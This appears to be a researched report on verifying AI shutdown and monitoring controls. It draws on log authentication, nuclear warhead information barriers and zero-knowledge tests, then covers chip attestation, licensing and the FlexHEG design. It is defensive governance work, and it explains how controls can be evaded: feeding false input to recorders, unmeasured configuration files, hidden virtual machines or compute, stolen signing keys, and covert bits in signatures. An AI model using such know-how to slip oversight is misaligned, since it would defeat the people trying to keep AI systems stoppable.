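An AI company could apply the same methods to the log of a shutdown control. In an append-only log, staff can add entries but cannot change old ones without leaving evidence. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an entry breaks the link to the next. A company that has the signing key could still rewrite the whole log and sign it again. If the recorder sends its latest hash to the inspector every minute, the company can rewrite at most the last minute of records without detection.

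The lawmakers who asked OpenAI for the logs of the July incident would also have needed such a hash, made in July, to rule out later editing.

Suppose a log records a stop order at 14:00:00 and "output halted" at 14:00:31. A valid signature can show a year later that nobody has changed those times. But it can't show that the output really halted, because the software may write "halted" when it sends the command and not when the servers respond. An inspector has to distinguish three kinds of failure:

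| Failure | Example | What the inspector finds | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered log | An administrator shortens a recorded four-minute delay to 30 seconds | The signature or hash does not match | Nothing to detect the change; other evidence to identify who made it |
| Missing log | The recorder loses power, or someone deletes an hour of entries | A gap in the numbering, or no new hash when one is due | Evidence of the cause and of what happened during the gap |
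| False input | Staff route work around the recorder or send it invented readings | A complete log with valid signatures | An independent measurement |

*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia protocol in which sensors sign data at the source and number every message. Each sensor's casing destroys the private key if it detects tampering. An intruder can then stop the sensor from reporting but cannot make it sign false records with that key.

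Signing a station's data does not protect against false input to the sensor. Simmons assumed a working sensor and looked only at ways to manipulate its data. If a country muffled an explosion by setting it off in a cavity, the station would sign an accurate record of a small tremor. Signed camera pictures and signed reports from chips have the same limitation.

The host's control over what a recorder receives matters more for AI logs than for seismic data. A host can weaken a seismic signal, but it can't easily control the ground around several stations at once. A recorder inside the host's own software receives only what that software sends it. The inspector could adapt Kennedy's idea of bringing a second instrument by submitting an ordinary-looking job without warning, ordering a stop, and measuring at the network cable whether output ceases. This tests the recorder on only one job. The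 inspector could also compare the computing listed in the log with the site's electricity use to look for unlogged work.

The host will also want to protect trade secrets in the log. Help Net Security reports a proposal to share AI logs for arms control inspections with privacy protections. Nuclear researchers have built a device that could help, the "Red Box" described in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*. It lets the host review signed data and black out parts without undermining the inspector's confidence in the rest. An agreement would have to limit what the host may remove, for instance by letting it black out customer names but not the times of stop orders.

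If the inspector supplies the recorder, the host should also be wary of data hidden in its signatures. According to Simmons, popular signature methods can hide a couple of hundred bits per signature. At 200 bits per signature and one signature a second, a rigged recorder could leak about two megabytes a day. Leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take more than 1,000 years, but a single signature could carry a 128-bit encryption key.

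## Information barriers in warhead inspection

The host of a warhead inspection can show the inspector almost nothing, whereas an AI company could black out the customer names in a log and leave much of it readable. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle 100 warheads and presents 100 sealed containers. The inspector has to confirm that they hold real warheads, because the host might dismantle dummies and keep the weapons. A detector can pick up the gamma rays and neutrons that warheads give off through a container, but the readings would also reveal how much plutonium or uranium is inside and how it is arranged. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that every nuclear weapon state treats these details as highly sensitive.

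US and Russian treaties have avoided the problem by focusing on missiles and bombers. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that no country has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled its warheads. Engineers have nevertheless been building information barriers for this purpose since around 1990.

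### Who handled the device last

A typical barrier encloses a radiation detector and a computer in a shielded case and shows the inspector only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. The host has to certify the device, which includes checking that it is safe to use near a nuclear weapon, and the inspector has to authenticate it.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes the host's check of the device as a prime opportunity for tampering, because the inspector might not be in the room. If the inspector then takes the device away for a final look, the host cannot be sure that the inspector has not hidden a transmitter in it. The two sides could examine it together, but this works better for wires and circuit boards than for modern chips, which contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across. Kowitt and colleagues say these components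 are much too small for X-rays to show.

After the measurement, the inspector would like to take the device apart to look for a hidden switch, but the host has reason to refuse because the device has handled secret data. Kütt and Glaser conclude that no system in thirty years has satisfied both a host and an inspector.

The two sides must also agree on what counts as a pass. In an attribute test, the barrier checks a few properties against agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that a host who knows the limits also knows which fakes will pass. If the limit is 500 grams, a host could remove plutonium from a warhead until slightly more than 500 grams remained. In a template test, the barrier compares the item with a reference warhead that the inspector already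 accepts. A template test is harder to fool, but it usually requires storing the reference measurement, which is itself secret.

### The Trilateral Initiative and its successors

Russia, the United States and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative on 17 September 1996, according to *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023). They wanted the IAEA to verify plutonium and uranium from weapons programmes even while the material was still in a classified form. Their experts chose attribute tests for this.

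*Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes the resulting machines, including a prototype that US experts demonstrated at Los Alamos in June 1999. The prototype identified the plutonium from its gamma rays, estimated its mass from its neutrons, and showed each result with a pair of red and green lights. Interlocks cut the power if something irregular happened. The prototype was a basis for discussion, and neither side had approved it for real inspections.

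In August 2000, three US laboratories showed a Russian delegation a machine that tested six attributes in about an hour. The team first measured two unclassified samples, an asymmetric set of plutonium plates and some plutonium oxide, to show that the machine worked. They then switched it to secure mode and measured a real US weapon component. Afterwards, the Russian visitors chose the oxide for a second measurement. The team also showed that the machine shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier. Losing power erased the detector data because the machine held them only in temporary memory.

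The mass limit of 500 grams is an example of an attribute that inspectors can check without learning anything secret. The US government had already made public that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much, so the Russians learned nothing new about the design from a green light.

| System | What it tested | Who built it | Certification and authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
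| Trilateral prototype, 1999 | Plutonium is present; less than 0.1 as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as in weapons-grade material; mass above a limit | US experts | Neither |
| US demonstration, 2000 | The same three, with a 500-gram limit; time since chemical separation; no oxide; symmetry to within 15 per cent | Three US laboratories | The US certified it and documented it as if Russia would authenticate it |
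| Next Generation system, 2005–2008 | Isotope ratio, mass and time since separation | A US team, from commercial parts | Commercial parts made authentication harder |
| AVNG, demonstrated in 2009 | The same three as the 1999 prototype | Russia, to a joint US–Russian design | Russia certified it; the design included aids to authentication |

The 2000 demonstration gave good evidence that a barrier could satisfy a host's security officers, but it gave the visitors much less reason to trust the machine's lights. The visitors could choose a sample, but American laboratories had built, certified and operated the machine. During the measurement of the weapon component, the visitors would not have noticed a hidden switch that turned every light green in secure mode. Measuring the oxide a second time, also in secure mode, was a sensible precaution against this, although a more elaborate switch could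 have distinguished the oxide from the weapon component.

The Next Generation team tried to avoid the problem by buying ordinary commercial equipment. The team could buy anonymously and select units at random, and a manufacturer that does not know who the buyer is has no reason to sabotage a particular computer. But the machine ran Windows XP Embedded from a CD-ROM image of about 400 megabytes, whereas the software for the 2000 machine would have fitted on a floppy disk. White observes that commercial parts made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

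The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, the new US and Russian administrations declared it a success and left individual states to negotiate agreements with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place. Rockwood and Shea suggest in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement drafted under the initiative could still be a basis for new agreements.

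### Britain and Norway try a joint design

Britain began working with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, in 2007. Because the NPT forbids Britain, as a nuclear-armed state, to help others acquire nuclear weapons, the engineers could not use or discuss any information about a real warhead. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that they first built an information barrier that detected cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in that both sides could discuss freely.

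A later version of the information barrier tested whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed limit. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the team tried it on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with European inspectors present. The team then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standards. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in assembly code, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. They described the barrier as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

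The two countries also rehearsed inspections. In December 2010, British staff played the nuclear-armed state of "Torland" at a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Norwegians played inspectors from "Luvania". The hosts insisted on supplying and operating the measuring equipment. In return, they accepted random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to slides by the UK government (2012).

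During the visit, Torland withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore could not identify routes for removing material or judge whether seals and detectors would work on the containers. They also could not rule out that something in the building would fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. Even a perfect information barrier would not have solved these problems, because its green light applies only to the object in front of the detector.

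### Picking devices at random

Random selection, as in the proposal for seismic stations, eases the conflict between certification and authentication. If the host supplies ten identical devices, the inspector can choose one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. Those nine have never been near a warhead, so the host loses no secrets.

Kowitt and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that the inspector supplies *n* copies and the host takes apart all but two and uses the remaining pair interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 per cent for ten copies.

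This formula gives the chance that two doctored copies both survive. An inspector who wanted to steal a secret would need to doctor only one. With ten copies, one doctored device would have a 20 per cent chance of being among the two survivors, and reducing that chance to 2 per cent would take 100 copies. The host could lower the risk of theft more cheaply by destroying both devices after use, but the inspector could then no longer examine them.

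Random selection also works only if nobody can tamper with the device after it is chosen. If the host keeps it in a storeroom overnight, the nine clean devices are no longer good evidence that it is clean too. The two sides would have to use it immediately or keep it under seal and in view.

### Proving a match without measuring the secret

A barrier has to protect secret data because its detector records them. Glaser, an arms control researcher at Princeton, worked with the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston on a way to avoid recording the data. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

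Glaser and colleagues illustrate the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that their counts match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he never knew how many marbles were already in those buckets.

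*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies this method to warheads, with neutrons in place of marbles. A neutron source stands on one side of the warhead and an array of detectors on the other. Each detector is a tube of gel containing many tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Thick or dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubble counts form a picture of its interior.

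To hide this picture, the host exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, so that each starts with the target number of bubbles minus its expected count. The example below uses invented counts and a target of 5,000 bubbles, the figure in the 2014 simulation.

| Detector | Bubbles loaded in advance | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 | 3,200 | 5,000 | 3,700 | 5,500 |
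| B | 900 | 4,100 | 5,000 | 4,100 | 5,000 |
| C | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 |

With a genuine warhead, every detector ends at about 5,000 bubbles, the same count as if nothing had stood in the beam. The inspector can predict this result before the inspection, so it reveals nothing about the design. Counts vary by chance, typically by the square root of the total, or about 71 bubbles here. The typical size of this variation is the same for every detector, so it also reveals nothing. The fake's counts at detectors A and C differ from 5,000 by 500, about seven times the typical variation.

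The host could cheat by loading detectors with the complement of the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare a set of detectors for each item, including the reference warhead, before the inspector randomly decides which set goes with which item. If the host has prepared one set for the reference and one for a fake, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of swapping them, which would make both items fail. A cheating host would therefore have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection in all of five rounds. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent after the fifth round.

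Testing several items at once also makes cheating easier to detect. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) consider a case with one reference and nine fakes. If a mismatched item had a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, the host's chance of escaping detection would be at most 19 per cent (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) before any repeat tests.

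### The 2016 experiment and its critics

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood represented the warhead, and seven bubble detectors stood behind it. The researchers exposed each pattern ten times for about four minutes and added up the counts, aiming for a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

The genuine pattern passed. Its counts differed from the target by about as much as expected by chance, since a genuine item would deviate at least that much 47 per cent of the time. A mirror image of the pattern, a pattern with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing all failed. For each, the probability that a genuine item would deviate so much was below one in a trillion.

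The last fake was closer to the genuine item, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one. Its probability was 1.3 per cent, so it would have failed an inspection that rejected anything below 5 per cent but passed one that rejected anything below 1 per cent. The 5 per cent threshold would also reject about one genuine item in 20. The paper recommends tighter criteria or repeated tests for a result like this. The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

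A Sandia panel had already identified several weaknesses in the method. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that the method proves only that the items are alike. If the host presents 100 identical empty containers, they all match. The inspector therefore has to have grounds other than the match for accepting that at least one item is a warhead, and has to keep track of that item between inspections. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) makes the same point about all template methods.

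The usual reply is that the inspector can choose a missile on active duty and take the reference from it. A country is unlikely to have put dummies on the missiles it relies on for deterrence, at least if it did not know which one an inspector would choose. This answer is reasonable for deployed weapons but weaker for a type of warhead that exists only in storage.

The panel was also concerned about failed tests, because any result other than a match reveals part of the picture that the host loaded. A slightly misplaced warhead would leave visible edges, and if the neutron source never switched on, the inspector would see the whole picture. Philippe and colleagues have both sides monitor the source with their own instruments, which should catch a large error in the exposure. The panel suggested reading the counts from all the detectors without recording their positions, so that a failed test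 would not produce a picture, but it was not sure that this would remove every leak. An inspector would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, which is awkward to demonstrate because of the same risk.

If each test took 40 minutes, as in the Princeton experiment, testing 100 warheads five times each would take about 333 hours, or two weeks of continuous work with one detector array. That seems feasible for a treaty between major powers, although real warheads may need longer exposures. Marleau and colleagues valued the inspector's last-minute choice most, and said that it would also work with other kinds of detector.

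### Chips too old to sabotage, and no chips at all

Kütt and Glaser kept the conventional barrier but built it around an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, reconstructed its entire circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. A chip with so few transistors leaves little room for a hidden function. Its designers also had no motive to include one, because nobody at the time expected the chip to measure warheads.

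The Apple compares an item's gamma rays with a template in 12 broad energy bands, which takes two to three minutes. The researchers took 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium-137 added, and the results of the two groups did not overlap. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for a person to read in full.

Using an old processor is a good answer to the fear of a switch hidden in the chip, but one could be hidden elsewhere, such as in the two new circuit cards the prototype needed for the detector. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, so the parties would also have to establish that their chip was an old one or check its circuit. Kütt and Glaser propose checking the circuit with high-resolution X-ray microscopy, and are considering replacing memory chips with punched cards so that people can see the program.

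Kowitt and colleagues designed an information barrier with no computer or software. Their 2026 barrier, built at MIT and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, consists of about 500 ordinary electronic parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to examine individually. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal from the detector.

The barrier relies on uranium-235's strong absorption of neutrons at particular energies. Neutrons leave the source in short pulses, and the faster ones reach the detector first, so the arrival time indicates the energy. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds after the pulse, where uranium-235 absorbs many of them, and between 95 and 105 microseconds, where it does not. It discards the rest. The inspector sees the two counts and divides the first by the second.

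These counts could still reveal how much uranium is present, so the host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The inspector sees only the combined effect of the foil and the item. The same foil stays in place for both the reference item and the inspected item, so their ratios should match if the items are alike. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) had introduced this kind of physical encryption, but with a digital recorder.

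In the test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and a fake made of depleted uranium gave 0.482, a difference of six times the measurement uncertainty. The researchers excluded some data because the neutron source was unstable. This was an easy case, since the materials were at opposite extremes of enrichment. The researchers have not yet tested the circuit with plutonium or with a fake that has the right material in the wrong shape. They also have not worked out how to certify the detector, power supply and cables, where someone could still hide a switch. Engineers have to adjust the circuit physically to change the time windows, which is inconvenient but also makes a secret change harder.

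Interest extends beyond the United States. In 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a zero-knowledge method that uses deep learning, according to Kowitt and colleagues. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a tabletop exercise on verifying warheads themselves.

No treaty has yet used any of these devices. The reasons are partly political, because treaties limited missiles and the governments behind the Trilateral Initiative lost interest, but the technology was also unfinished. In 2011, Britain and Norway held a workshop for the United States and 12 non-nuclear states, which concluded that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development. Kütt and Glaser argue that a barrier should be ready before the next opportunity for deep cuts. The end of the Trilateral Initiative supports their argument, since political interest lasted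 only about six years.

### A green light for an AI shutdown control

An AI company's main secrets are its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its users' data and its code. An inspector of a shutdown control needs none of these. The inspector only needs to know whether the control is present and unaltered, which a green light could convey.

Comparison is easier with software. The inspector and the company can agree on a reference version of the control and calculate its hash. At a later visit, a matching hash shows that the file is the same, without the random variation of a neutron count. The reference version is also easier to trust than a reference warhead, because the inspector can order a shutdown and watch the system stop, while nobody can detonate a warhead to prove that it is real.

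However, the reference would go out of date much faster. A warhead's design can stay the same for years, but a company that updates its software every week would need about 50 new references a year, each with its own test. To avoid this, engineers could keep the shutdown control separate from the rest of the software and change it rarely.

The neutron methods have no equivalent for software. A beam passes through the actual object, and the host cannot choose how many neutrons a piece of steel will block. A hash comes from a computer that the host controls, which could calculate it from a clean file while the servers run a modified version. A mathematical zero-knowledge proof could show that hidden code has an agreed property, but it would apply to the code that the company supplied, which might not be the code in use. Signed reports from chips address this gap, though the inspector then has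 to trust the chip maker's keys.

Several of the other nuclear solutions carry over well:

- **Joint design.** The British and Norwegian engineers used cobalt-60 so that they could talk freely. An AI company and an inspector could develop their equipment on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and involve the company's own model only at the end.
- **Random selection.** If the company orders 20 identical cut-off controllers, the inspector can choose which two to install and dismantle the rest. A controller that only switches the power never handles weights or user data, so the inspector can eventually take apart the installed ones too. A warhead inspector can't do this with a barrier that has measured a secret.
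- **Simple hardware.** A power cut-off could consist of a few dozen parts that both sides can check. A monitoring control usually cannot, because a 10-gigabit connection carries 1.25 billion bytes a second and the Apple's processor runs at about one million cycles a second. Barriers that inspect a data centre's network traffic therefore need modern chips, with all the difficulties of authenticating them.
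- **A one-bit answer.** A yes or no reveals very little if the question is fixed. But answers add up, like the hidden bits in the missile-silo scheme, so an inspector who could choose new questions at each visit might gradually extract a secret. The agreement should list the questions in advance, just as a treaty would fix the time windows for the neutron counts.

An inspector could not tell from a red light what had gone wrong. A hash changes completely if an engineer corrects a spelling mistake in the control's code, so a harmless update and sabotage would both turn the light red. The company and the inspector would need to agree on what happens next, such as a live shutdown test that day and a review of the changed lines by someone both sides accept.

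An attribute test, such as checking that output stops within 35 seconds, could complement the hash. It measures how the control performs and reveals nothing new if the company has already published the figure, as OpenAI has. The test has the same weakness as the 500-gram limit, because a company that knows the exact test can build a control that passes it but fails in other conditions. The inspector should therefore vary the time of the test, the servers and the workload.

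The 2010 exercise suggests that companies would also have to disclose some information they normally keep confidential. A green light on one cut-off doesn't show whether there is a second power supply, and an inspector without the wiring plans would be as confused as the visitors to Torland were. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend asking why each piece of information is secret, because a host can share some of it safely under a confidentiality agreement. A wiring plan would help a saboteur, but the company can compensate by changing locks and guards, whereas it cannot take back a leaked copy of its model weights.

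## AI chips that report on their own controls

A company's server could report the hash of a clean file while running modified shutdown software. Attestation therefore has the chip do the reporting. The chip records the software it loads at start-up and signs the record with a key that the server's owner should be unable to reach. This process relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot normally read or alter. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains the process for people who work on AI agreements.

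### How a chip reports its software

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the server starts, permanent code in the chip measures the next piece of software before running it, which means calculating its hash. Each piece then measures the one after it, up to the operating system and the shutdown software.
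3. The chip combines these hashes in a register. Software can add to the register but cannot set it back without a restart.
4. The inspector sends a new random number, called a nonce.
5. The chip puts the register's value, its own firmware version and the nonce into a report and signs it.
6. The inspector checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, then compares the register's value with one calculated in advance from software that the inspector has reviewed.

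Suppose the hashes of the firmware, operating system and shutdown software are 31, 58 and 12. To update its register, the chip multiplies the old value by 10, adds the new hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at zero and goes to 31, then 77, then 6, so the inspector expects 6. If an engineer edits the shutdown software and its hash becomes 13, the register ends at 7. If the software is missing, it stays at 77. Real hashes are long enough that nobody can find a substitute program that brings the register back to the approved value. The nonce prevents the company from sending a report that it saved before the change.

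An AI server needs more than one report because the model does most of its computing on graphics processors (GPUs), while the software that manages them, probably including any stop command, runs on an ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100 GPU can sign a report on its own firmware, and the server can attach this report to the one from the ordinary processor. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, which large models need.

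Companies already use attestation to sell privacy. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have published designs for AI services in which the customer's app checks a signed report before it sends any data. The report is meant to show that the operator cannot read the customer's messages. Gloria Z hopes inspectors can build on these products, because the same check works with a different approved value. This would be easier than persuading companies to install equipment that only an inspector wants.

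### What a matching report leaves open

A matching report proves only that a particular chip loaded a particular version of the shutdown software. The most likely gap is a setting that the chip does not measure. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design and, according to Gloria Z, emphasised that incomplete measurement creates vulnerabilities. If the shutdown software reads its alert threshold from an unmeasured file, an engineer can raise the threshold without changing the report. The inspector would know as little about the threshold as outsiders knew about missile targets in 1994. Tinfoil includes its configuration file in the measurement, and a small program enforces the file's requirements at start-up.

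The measurement is also taken only when the software loads. An intruder who later exploits a flaw in the operating system could change the shutdown software while it runs, and the measurement would stay the same. A hash also doesn't test whether software works correctly, so a program with a serious bug produces a matching report every time.

The chip also has no information about anything beyond its connectors. The stop command could run correctly and send its signal to a relay that a technician has disconnected. Only a live shutdown test would reveal the disconnection.

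A single server can also run several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share chips. The operator could run an approved virtual machine with every control in place alongside one with no controls, and the approved machine's report would still be valid. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the operator hid 1 per cent of this capacity, the hidden part would perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. It would take about 116 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit on training in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The operator could run a finished model on a much smaller hidden share.

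Inspectors could look for hidden work by checking a GPU's electricity and network use, and by having it run a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. If the GPU has something else in its memory, it will return the result too late. Neither check covers a chip that the inspector doesn't know exists, so attestation also needs a reliable list of chips.

Finally, the inspector has to trust the chip makers. Whoever controls the certificates at Nvidia, Intel or AMD could in principle produce a valid report for software that no chip ever loaded. A US regulator might accept that risk, but a Chinese inspector at an American data centre probably would not. The Chinese inspector would probably prefer evidence that does not depend on trusted chips, such as measurements on the network cables.

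### Why attestation needs physical protection

Researchers with physical access have broken commercial secure hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that Nvidia did not claim its protected mode was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the chip's private key as the main thing to protect when a chip reports its location, because someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be anywhere. Someone with the key could also use another computer to sign a perfect report on software while the real server ran without the control.

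The inspector therefore needs evidence that nobody has opened the server since it left the factory. The host's locked cages and security cameras are a reasonable defence against a dishonest employee, but an inspector who suspects the host would need separate seals and cameras.

Since seals are impractical on ordinary server cabinets, a company could run its shutdown software on two or three dedicated machines in the same sealed cabinet as the cut-off relay. The inspector would request reports from those machines between visits and, during visits, test whether the rest of the data centre responds to their commands. This would protect the machines that give the shutdown order but leave the model's own servers unattested.

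### Chips that need a licence to run

Attestation reports on a control, but people still have to stop the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, which makes the chip itself fail-closed by letting it perform operations only if it holds a cryptographic licence. Nitzberg's chip, which needs a message from the authorities every minute, is a version of this with very short licences.

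Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which the chip generates a random number and the licensing authority signs a licence that includes it. The chip checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits, then adds to a usage allowance. The allowance falls as the chip works, and the chip stops functioning when it reaches zero. Petrie would repeat this check in thousands of small blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential piece of logic. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

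| What someone does | What happens | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the licence | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | It runs until then, and a network fault would stop honest users too |
| Sends an old licence again | The chip rejects it because the random number is out of date | An operator might save up allowance by leaving chips idle |
| Forges a licence with a stolen signing key | The chip accepts it | One stolen key could work on every chip of that type |
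| Strips the check out of the firmware | The chip refuses to load firmware without the maker's signature | The maker could sign such a version, or someone could attack the chip physically |
| Uses chips that never had the check | Nothing stops them | Older chips remain useful for years |

The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can stop a chip. If licences last three months, a chip that renewed yesterday can run for almost three months after the authority decides not to renew its licence again. That may be fast enough to enforce a treaty, but it is too slow for an emergency. One-minute licences for 10,000 chips would require about 167 signatures a second. A computer could manage this easily, but a two-minute fault in the connection would halt the whole data centre.

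Some operators keep their chips off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest bringing licences in through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so nothing can leak out. But the chip could not send its random number to the authority over this link, so it would need another way to detect an old licence, such as a secure clock.

Under a licensing scheme from RAND, a GPU without a licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. Ansari compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks paid features on Intel's chips. The comparison suggests that the licensing mechanism is practical, but cutting performance to 1 per cent is a poor way to shut down a model. Together, 10,000 restricted GPUs would have as much computing power as 100 unrestricted ones, which might be enough to keep a dangerous model running.

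Unlike a cut-off in one building, licensing could stop a copy of the model that someone had moved elsewhere. This would work only if the copy ran on licensed chips and the authority either knew which licences to refuse or was willing to refuse them all.

### The FlexHEG design

Petrie and Aarne combine reporting and licensing in a system called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their study. The design has two main components and a recommended way of connecting them to the AI chip:

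- The **guarantee processor** is a small separate processor that observes what the AI chip does, checks it against agreed rules and signs the result. It contains none of the AI chip's trade secrets, so its designers could publish every detail, and inspectors could compare randomly chosen processors with the published design.
- The **secure enclosure** protects the guarantee processor and the AI chip from physical interference.
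- The **interlock** places a FlexHEG component on the only route by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor can then watch this traffic or halt it, even if nobody trusts the AI chip's own software.

A tamper-indicating enclosure is enough for checking how chips were used in the past, because a host who opens many of them risks discovery. But it can't guarantee a promise about future use, since a host that no longer cares about discovery could break the enclosures open and keep using the chips. To prevent that, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently as soon as it detected an intrusion. An off-switch needs this kind of enclosure, because people may need to use the switch just when the host stops cooperating.

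Building such an enclosure for an AI chip is difficult. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for tools. Broken chips need replacing, but the design works best if nobody opens the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting many chips inside one enclosure, with spares, so that the system can tolerate a few failures. A shared enclosure would be quicker to build, but an attacker who defeated it would reach all the chips inside.

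The most practical place for the interlock may be the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which another company can replace without redesigning the GPU. But GPUs in the same server or rack also exchange data over faster direct links. On an H100, these links carry 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network. An interlock on the network card could therefore isolate a model from the outside world while its GPUs kept working together over the direct links. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the direct links as well would use about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power, compared with 0.5 per cent for the network route. They guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in normal circumstances and 5 per cent if regulations required it.

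The rules inside the guarantee processor would need updating, and whoever controlled the updates would control the chips. FlexHEG would accept a new rule only if a set number of parties had signed it, for example three of five governments. No single government could then impose a shutdown rule or remove one. Three acting together could do either, and three that refused to sign could delay an urgent security fix. Hosts might also decline to install an update they disliked, so each licence could specify the oldest version of the rules that a chip may run.

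Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the second half of the decade. They estimated that an outside project would cost between $10 million and $100 million and could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fitted existing hardware easily. If chip makers had to build the system into new chips, those chips would take roughly 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in advanced AI development.

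A prototype that measures a chip's power use existed by 2025. A year later, Ansari found that nobody had manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attacks, so the 2027 target now looks unlikely to be met. But a shutdown control could use a simpler version. The hardest research in the FlexHEG plan is on automatically checking what a program is doing, whereas a licensed off-switch only needs to check a signature and keep time. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might make existing chips require occasional authorisation. Chipmakers would have to help, and the result would be less secure than purpose-built hardware.

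### The April 2026 feasibility taxonomy

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI and rated each on a four-point scale. The table shows the ones that matter most for shutdown and monitoring controls.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Site inspections; coarse monitoring of electricity use; suspension of a customer's account by a cloud provider |
| Near term | Attestation with existing commercial chips; software that estimates a chip's location; a registry of chips |
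| Needs research and development | Attestation that can withstand a hostile state; FlexHEG; off-switches in chips; remote disablement |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval by several parties before a training run; limits on connections built into chips |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. A national regulator can already get useful information from cloud providers because they must obey its laws. Rival states would need evidence and controls that stay reliable even when the other's government tries to defeat them, and most of the hardware for this exists only as designs. Site inspection is an important exception, because a treaty would need it and inspectors could start now. Ansari advises governments to fund the missing research and not to pass laws that depend on its success before it has succeeded.

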